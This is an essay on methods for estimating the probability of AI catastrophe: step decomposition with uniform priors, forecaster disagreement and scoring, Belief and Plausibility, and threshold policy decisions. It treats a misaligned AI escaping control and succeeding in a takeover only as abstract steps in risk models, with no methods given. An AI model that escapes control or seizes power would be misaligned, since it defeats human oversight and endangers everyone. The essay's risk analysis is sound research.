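People can estimate the chance of a catastrophe that nobody has witnessed, such as a large asteroid impact. Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can relate frequency to energy, so they can extrapolate to impacts larger than any they have seen. Data from nuclear tests help them work out how large an impact would raise enough dust to ruin world agriculture.

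Forecasters have begun to collect the material for something similar with AI. *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) describes a project involving the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock, in which AI forecasters predict the chance that AI will cause losses of different sizes, from a billion pounds or a thousand lives up to a tenth of the world's population. Harford thinks we may learn something about the larger losses from the smaller ones, which people can observe. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* also covers both ends of the scale, with questions about financial losses from cybercrime and about a catastrophe that kills over 10% of humanity.

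However, extrapolating over such a wide range is hard, because we cannot tell from a handful of incidents how quickly losses become rarer as they get larger. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI causes a loss above $1 billion once a year. If the frequency of losses above a given size is inversely proportional to that size, a loss above $10 trillion happens once in 10,000 years. If it is inversely proportional to the square root of that size, such a loss happens once in 100 years.

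The process may also change. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal points out that AI has caused too few deaths to establish a trend, and that any trend would describe current AI rather than the future systems people worry about. Large asteroids obey the same laws of motion as small ones, but nobody knows whether a takeover by a highly capable AI would have much in common with the accidents of today's systems.

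For some inputs, though, modellers can replace part of the guesswork with tests. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading generalist forecasters estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic with over 100,000 deaths in 2028. They also estimated how that chance would change if language models passed certain evaluations or if governments and companies adopted certain safeguards. The experts thought that passing some of these evaluations would raise the risk substantially. Anyone can run an evaluation to see whether a model passes, but estimating how a pass would affect the number of epidemics still takes judgment.

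The claim that the decisive inputs lack data and theory is therefore too broad. It is mostly false for cyberattacks and partly true for biological attacks, but it seems entirely true for the chance that a misaligned system's takeover attempt would succeed.

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk because the true risk may be zero and research could show whether it is. They compare it to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. Further measurements resolved the uncertainty.

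The comparison partly undermines their argument. Astronomers' 2% estimate was a good basis for a decision before the later measurements arrived, because they had measured the orbit, knew roughly how wrong the measurements might be and could calculate the probability from that. So a probability can be good enough for policy even when it reflects only ignorance that research could remove. Modellers of AI takeover have no equivalent calculation. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* rejects the idea of setting speculative risks aside until they become immediate.

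### Ignorance in one step, three steps or six

A default distribution may not be a neutral choice, even when a modeller has neither data nor a theory. If an analyst who claims to know nothing about the chance of an AI catastrophe gives it a uniform distribution from 0 to 100%, the mean is 50%, and the analyst should act on that probability.

A colleague who knows just as little splits the question into three steps: whether somebody builds a dangerous system, whether it escapes control, and whether it then defeats everyone who tries to stop it. The colleague gives the probability of each step, conditional on the steps before it, an independent uniform distribution. The mean probability of catastrophe is now 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 12.5%.

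| Number of steps, each with a uniform distribution | Mean | Median | Chance that the final probability is above 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 90% |
| 3 | 12.5% | 6.9% | 40% |
| 6 | 1.6% | 0.3% | 3% |

The medians are easiest to find with logarithms. If a quantity is uniform between 0 and 1, minus its natural logarithm has an exponential distribution with a mean of 1. For three steps, the sum of three such terms has a gamma distribution with a median of 2.67, so the median of the product is e^(−2.67), or 6.9%.

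The result also depends on whether the analyst lists the conditions for a catastrophe or the conditions for avoiding one. Another analyst might list three things that must all go right to avoid a catastrophe, and give each a uniform distribution. The mean chance that all three go right is 12.5%, so the mean chance of catastrophe is 87.5%. None of these analysts has any evidence, yet their answers range from 1.6% to 87.5%.

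Dropping the assumption of independence helps only a little. If the probabilities of the steps are all uniform but always equal to each other, the mean of the final probability is 25% for three steps and 14% for six. An analyst could restore consistency by fixing the final probability first. For it to have a mean of 50%, the means of the independent steps must average 79% if there are three steps and 89% if there are six. But then the uniform distribution no longer represents ignorance about a step, and the analyst has no reason to apply it to the whole question instead of the parts. The maximum-entropy rule doesn't help, since the distribution it produces also depends on the scale and on how the analyst divides the possibilities.

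Giving each step's probability an interval from 0 to 1 avoids the problem, because the product also lies between 0 and 1 however many steps there are, but it provides no information. Once an analyst uses habitual limits instead, the range depends on the number of steps. If somebody thinks it prudent never to go below 10% or above 90%, three steps give a range from 0.1% to 73%, while six give a range from 0.0001% to 53%.

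Forecasters can reply that they split questions because it lets them use more knowledge. In an online discussion about forecasting nuclear war, Jhrosenberg and a colleague argued that breaking the problem into pieces makes forecasting easier and moves it closer to a calculable risk. This is right when the pieces have their own evidence, as the parts of a reactor do. Splitting an AI catastrophe model also separates the steps with some evidence, such as how soon capable systems will arrive, from those with none. But it can't supply the missing evidence, and if modelers use a default distribution for those steps, the number of steps will determine the answer.

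### Scoring the forecasters

That leaves expert judgment, but forecasters disagree widely about how likely an AI catastrophe is. In *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, 22 forecasters and specialists with opposing views worked together on the question. The "concerned" participants gave a 20% chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, and the "skeptical" ones gave 0.12%. Narayanan and Kapoor point to a similar spread in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, where the middle half of the AI experts' answers ran from 0.25% to 12%. They also examined the forecasters' reasons and found much the same speculation that anyone might offer about superintelligent AI.

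Narayanan and Kapoor think a track record can't show which forecasters to trust on rare events. They imagine two forecasters who answer different sets of questions, with true probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1. One always gives the true probability. The other does the same but never goes below 1%, and so overestimates every event less likely than that. They calculate that, under the logarithmic score, it would take on the order of a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure that the first forecaster gets the better score.

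That number is much larger than it needs to be. It was calculated by assuming that the two forecasters answer different questions, nearly all about ordinary events that they predict equally well. About 1,400 questions are enough if both forecasters answer the same ones and a judge compares them only where their answers differ. That is a lot for a person to answer, but not for an AI forecaster. People can therefore detect a habit of overestimating the probability of rare events, if they can find enough rare events to ask about.

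It is harder to show that the questions a forecaster has answered well are similar enough to the one being asked. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of someone who predicts elections very accurately and then predicts that aliens will land within a year. The election record is no evidence that the person can predict alien landings. Predicting an AI takeover seems more like predicting an alien landing than an election, though forecasters can at least practise on related questions.

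The results of that practice are mixed. According to *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026), AI forecasters now equal or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions. About a year earlier, however, they did significantly worse on conditional questions, which ask how likely one thing is if another happens. Every step after the first in an AI catastrophe model is a conditional question. Researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute are studying forecasts of cause and effect with a computer strategy game, because they can reload a saved game, change one thing and see what follows. This may show whether a forecaster understands causes in general, but it provides no evidence about AI in particular.

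Since the tournament, the best forecasters, who now include AIs as well as humans, have continued to underestimate AI progress. In the summer of 2026 they gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics that year, and it did. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that forecasts of AI catastrophe are instead too high. They argue that people who think AI is extremely powerful are more likely to become AI researchers, and that people who worry about existential risk are more likely to take up forecasting. Both biases may be real, but nobody can correct for the second because nobody can measure it.

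Reciprocal scoring, a proposed substitute for scoring against outcomes, rewards forecasters for predicting one another's forecasts. It worked about as well as ordinary scoring in tests that included the effects of Covid-19 policies. Narayanan and Kapoor object that it depends on forecasters getting closer to the truth when they work harder, which is doubtful when they have no evidence to work with. Forecasters can also score well by staying close to the published medians from the last tournament, which would increase agreement without anyone having learned anything.

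The premise that nobody can score these judgments on similar cases is true of the last steps of a takeover, but much less true of the early ones.

### The dispute over policy

Suppose a $1 billion safety measure would remove a tenth of the risk of a $10 trillion loss. If the risk is p, the expected saving is 0.1 × p × $10 trillion, or p × $1 trillion, so the measure pays for itself if p is above 0.1%. A government that cares only about expected cost and turns the measure down has acted as if p were below 0.1%.

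Bayesians usually reply to people who refuse to give a probability that every decision implies something about the probability anyway, so it is better to state it openly and let others criticise it. Doom Debates' *P(Doom) Estimates Shouldn't Inform Policy??* (2024), a podcast episode, accused Narayanan and Kapoor of misunderstanding the basics of Bayesian reasoning. *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, by a product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus, made the more practical case that probabilities help policymakers find the key uncertainties and let everyone see who predicts AI progress well.

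The Bayesian reply is sound but limited. The government's refusal implies only that p is below 0.1%, and only if the government accepts the other figures and considers only expected cost. The reply also doesn't improve any particular estimate. Narayanan and Kapoor largely agree that people can assign probabilities to unique events, but they argue that the existing estimates for AI are so poorly supported that officials would do better without them.

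In *AI as Normal Technology*, they recommended policies that help, or at least do no harm, if the assumptions behind them turn out to be false. In their latest statement, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), they accept that restricting a technology before it has caused harm may sometimes be warranted, but they want a stronger justification for it. They prefer resilience, which includes better computer security in hospitals and power grids and better screening of orders for synthetic biological material. They expect attempts to keep dangerous AI capabilities out of circulation to delay their spread by a few months at most.

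*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* has a weak point, which a reader identified in the comments. Narayanan and Kapoor say that restricting AI development is likely to increase existential risk, but it is hard to see how they could know this if nobody can estimate that risk. They want policies that help even if the risk is negligible, and the reader asked why policies shouldn't also have to help if the risk is high.

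Others have looked for a way to decide without a precise figure. In the essay *Radical Optionality*, Christoph Winter and Charlie Bullock of the research institute LawAI argue that governments should build the capacity to respond to a broad range of scenarios, because there is a "real possibility" that AI will transform the world within ten years and deep uncertainty about what such AI would do. This argument needs much less than a probability distribution, but it still needs the chance to meet the rough threshold of a "real possibility", since someone who puts it at one in a million would presumably not spend much on preparing.

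Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, proposes replacing a single probability with two numbers, Belief and Plausibility. Belief is the strength of the evidence for an outcome, and Plausibility is one minus the strength of the evidence against it. For example, suppose you have seen three sides of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank. The Belief that you will roll a star is 1/6, because you know of one star. The Plausibility is 4/6, because you know of two blank sides and any of the other four could have a star. Lohn thinks uniform and bell-shaped distributions impose a structure on AI risk that analysts can rarely justify.

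Belief and Plausibility together describe ignorance better than a single probability does, but the result of combining experts still depends on the analyst's choices. In Lohn's example, one expert is 15% sure of a catastrophe and another is 20% sure. If the rest of each expert's judgment is ignorance, the combined Belief is 32% and the Plausibility is 100%. If the rest is confidence that no catastrophe will happen, one standard rule gives a Belief of 3% and a Plausibility of 32%, while another gives 4.2% for both. Lohn admits that this is an important shortcoming and that officials should be as sceptical of experts' Belief figures as of their probabilities.

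The public argument is now sharper than the technical one. Recht (2026), in *The Doom Franchise*, argues that computed forecasts of doom create an "illusory objectivity" that takes political choices away from the public. Recht adds that scenarios such as *AI 2027* are closer to design documents than forecasts, because companies are spending trillions of dollars to make them come true. If so, that is reason to take the early steps of those scenarios more seriously. Pinker (2026), in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, attacks Scott Alexander's estimate of a one-in-five to one-in-three chance that AI will wipe out humanity. Harford suggests, more mildly, that trading such numbers may be a poor way to start a conversation about what to do. Harford gives the example of a mainframe maker that carefully forecast the world's demand for computing power without thinking seriously about whether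 people would want mainframes.

How much support a probability needs depends on what it is used for, though both sides tend to write as if it were either fit for policy or not. An official may want to know what to study next, whether one measure is worth its price, or how large the expected loss is. *Existential risk assessment*, a reply in an academic exchange about methods, stresses that the right kind of claim depends on the context in which people use it. The conclusion that no method yields a probability fit for policy is wrong because it doesn't distinguish between these uses.

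### Finding out what to study

Screening only requires the modeller to rank the inputs by their influence on the answer. Default distributions can help, but only if their ranges reflect some knowledge. If all six steps have the same uniform distribution, they have equal influence and can't be ranked.

Suppose a modeller can defend a range of 60% to 95% for the chance that companies will build highly capable systems, but nothing narrower than 1% to 80% for the chance that a takeover attempt would succeed. Moving the first input across its range changes the final probability by a factor of 1.6, while moving the second changes it by a factor of 80. The modeller can see that the second input deserves more work without knowing the shape of either distribution.

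But more work may not be possible, because nobody can run a trial takeover. Between May 2022 and October 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute tried to address this with "conditional trees", a method for generating forecasting questions, which it applied to risks from advanced AI. Its researchers judged each question by its value of information, which is high if the answer would greatly change the forecast that matters. The answer to such a question about the next few years can serve as partial evidence about a step that nobody can observe. Experts must still judge how far the forecast should move, but they can make and record that judgment before they know the answer.

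### Deciding whether a measure is worth its price

To justify the $1 billion measure, a modeller needs only a reason to believe that the risk is above 0.1%, and lower bounds may be enough to provide one. If the catastrophe takes three steps, each with a conditional probability of at least 10%, the risk is at least 0.1%. With six steps, each probability would have to be at least 32% to give the same bound. A modeller can argue for these minimums without choosing any distribution, and other routes to catastrophe would only raise the total.

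The forecasters' disagreement doesn't affect this decision, because the measure is worth buying on either group's estimate. It saves an expected $200 billion at the concerned group's 20% and $1.2 billion at the sceptical group's 0.12%. It would not be worth buying for someone who puts the risk at 0.01%.

A default distribution is much less suitable, because the analyst can move the answer across the threshold by adding steps. With uniform distributions, the mean is 0.2% with nine steps and 0.098% with ten, so adding the tenth step makes the measure a bad investment.

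The case for a larger measure is more sensitive to the estimates of probability and loss. Suppose a restriction on AI development costs $1 trillion and removes half of the same risk. It is worth the cost only if the risk is above 20%, so even the concerned group would be undecided. If officials value the loss at $1,000 trillion, because it includes the deaths of most of humanity, the threshold falls to 0.2%, and the concerned group accepts the restriction but the sceptical group doesn't. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that with a large enough loss, as in Pascal's wager, almost any probability justifies almost any policy. A threshold calculation at least shows which combinations of probability and loss would justify the policy.

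The threshold also depends on the measure's effect, which the calculation treats as known. The threshold would be 10% if the measure removed only a thousandth of the risk, and no probability would justify a measure that increased the risk. Narayanan and Kapoor say that the effects of AI policies are uncertain in direction as well as size, which is a stronger objection to threshold decisions than the lack of a precise p. Another reader of their 2024 essay noted that AI risk lacks even a clear baseline for measuring such effects. Climate scientists can describe a world without efforts to cut emissions, but a world without efforts to control AI is harder to describe because companies have to make their products controllable to some extent to sell them. Bounds therefore work best for measures that are very unlikely to do harm, such as paying for independent tests or stronger computer security.

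### Computing an expected loss

A full cost-benefit analysis adds up expected gains and losses, so it needs the mean probability itself, which is a much more demanding requirement. For the $1 billion measure, the expected saving is $500 billion with one uniform distribution, $125 billion with three and $16 billion with six. All three savings exceed the cost, but an official ranking the measure against a vaccination programme or a flood barrier would need to know which is right.

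Experts' answers have the same problem. Averaging the two groups' estimates of 20% and 0.12% gives 10%, while the geometric mean of the odds, a popular alternative, gives 1.7%. The expected saving is $101 billion with the first method and $17 billion with the second, and the difference comes entirely from the choice of method.

Some analysts would avoid the mean altogether. In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, Bates multiplied the very uncertain probabilities of a series of steps and reached a best estimate of about 1.6% for a catastrophe from out-of-control AI. Bates argued that "means are misleading" in such calculations and emphasized that the risk is more likely than not to be below 3%. In the comments on *Dissolving AI Risk*, readers questioned using geometric means by default, and the reply conceded that there was a reasonable case for simple means.

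The simple mean is the right one for calculating an expected loss. In the three-step example, half of the distribution lies below 6.9%, but an official has to choose before anyone learns which half contains the true probability, so the expected loss is 12.5% of the damage. Bates's point is still useful because, when a few high values supply most of the mean, the result depends on the part of the distribution the modeller knows least about.

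### What each method can support

| Method | Ranking the inputs | Threshold decision | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted curve | Yes, for inputs with measurements | If every plausible curve gives the same decision | Only if all the important inputs have relevant data |
| Truncation | If the ranking is the same without the cut | Only at a physical limit | Only at a physical limit |
| Surrogate data | If the range allows for the mismatch | If the known bias works against the decision | If the modeller can correct the bias |
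| Uniform, triangular or log-uniform default | If the ranges rest on some knowledge | If the decision survives other shapes and numbers of steps | No |
| Maximum entropy | If the constraints are true | If it survives other scales and steps | Only if the mean is already known |
| Expert judgment | Yes | If all the credible experts fall on one side | If the experts have done well on similar questions |
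| Bounds or scenarios | Yes | If the whole range falls on one side | No, only a range of totals |

Fitted curves suit the early inputs of an AI catastrophe model, such as the growth of time horizons. They aren't enough for the whole model, because knowing more precisely when a capable system will arrive doesn't reduce the uncertainty about whether it would take over. Surrogate data can support a decision when the modeller knows the direction of their bias. For example, if past attacks by people without AI already justify spending on computer security, and AI makes attacks easier, then the spending is justified with AI too. Modellers don't know the direction of the bias when the surrogate data come from coups or extinct species.

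Truncation is the riskiest of these methods for an AI catastrophe model, because a modeller who cuts off losses above $1 trillion as implausible removes the event the model is meant to study.

If the modeller already knows the mean, maximum entropy adds nothing to the estimate of expected loss, because it returns the same mean and the calculation requires only that. If the modeller doesn't know the mean, maximum entropy gives arbitrary figures such as the 50%, 12.5% and 1.6%.

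Expert judgment is the only method in the table that could produce an expected loss for an AI takeover, because the others need data, a known mean or a physical limit. But expert judgment can justify an input only if the expert has a track record on similar questions, and no expert has one for the chance that a takeover attempt succeeds.
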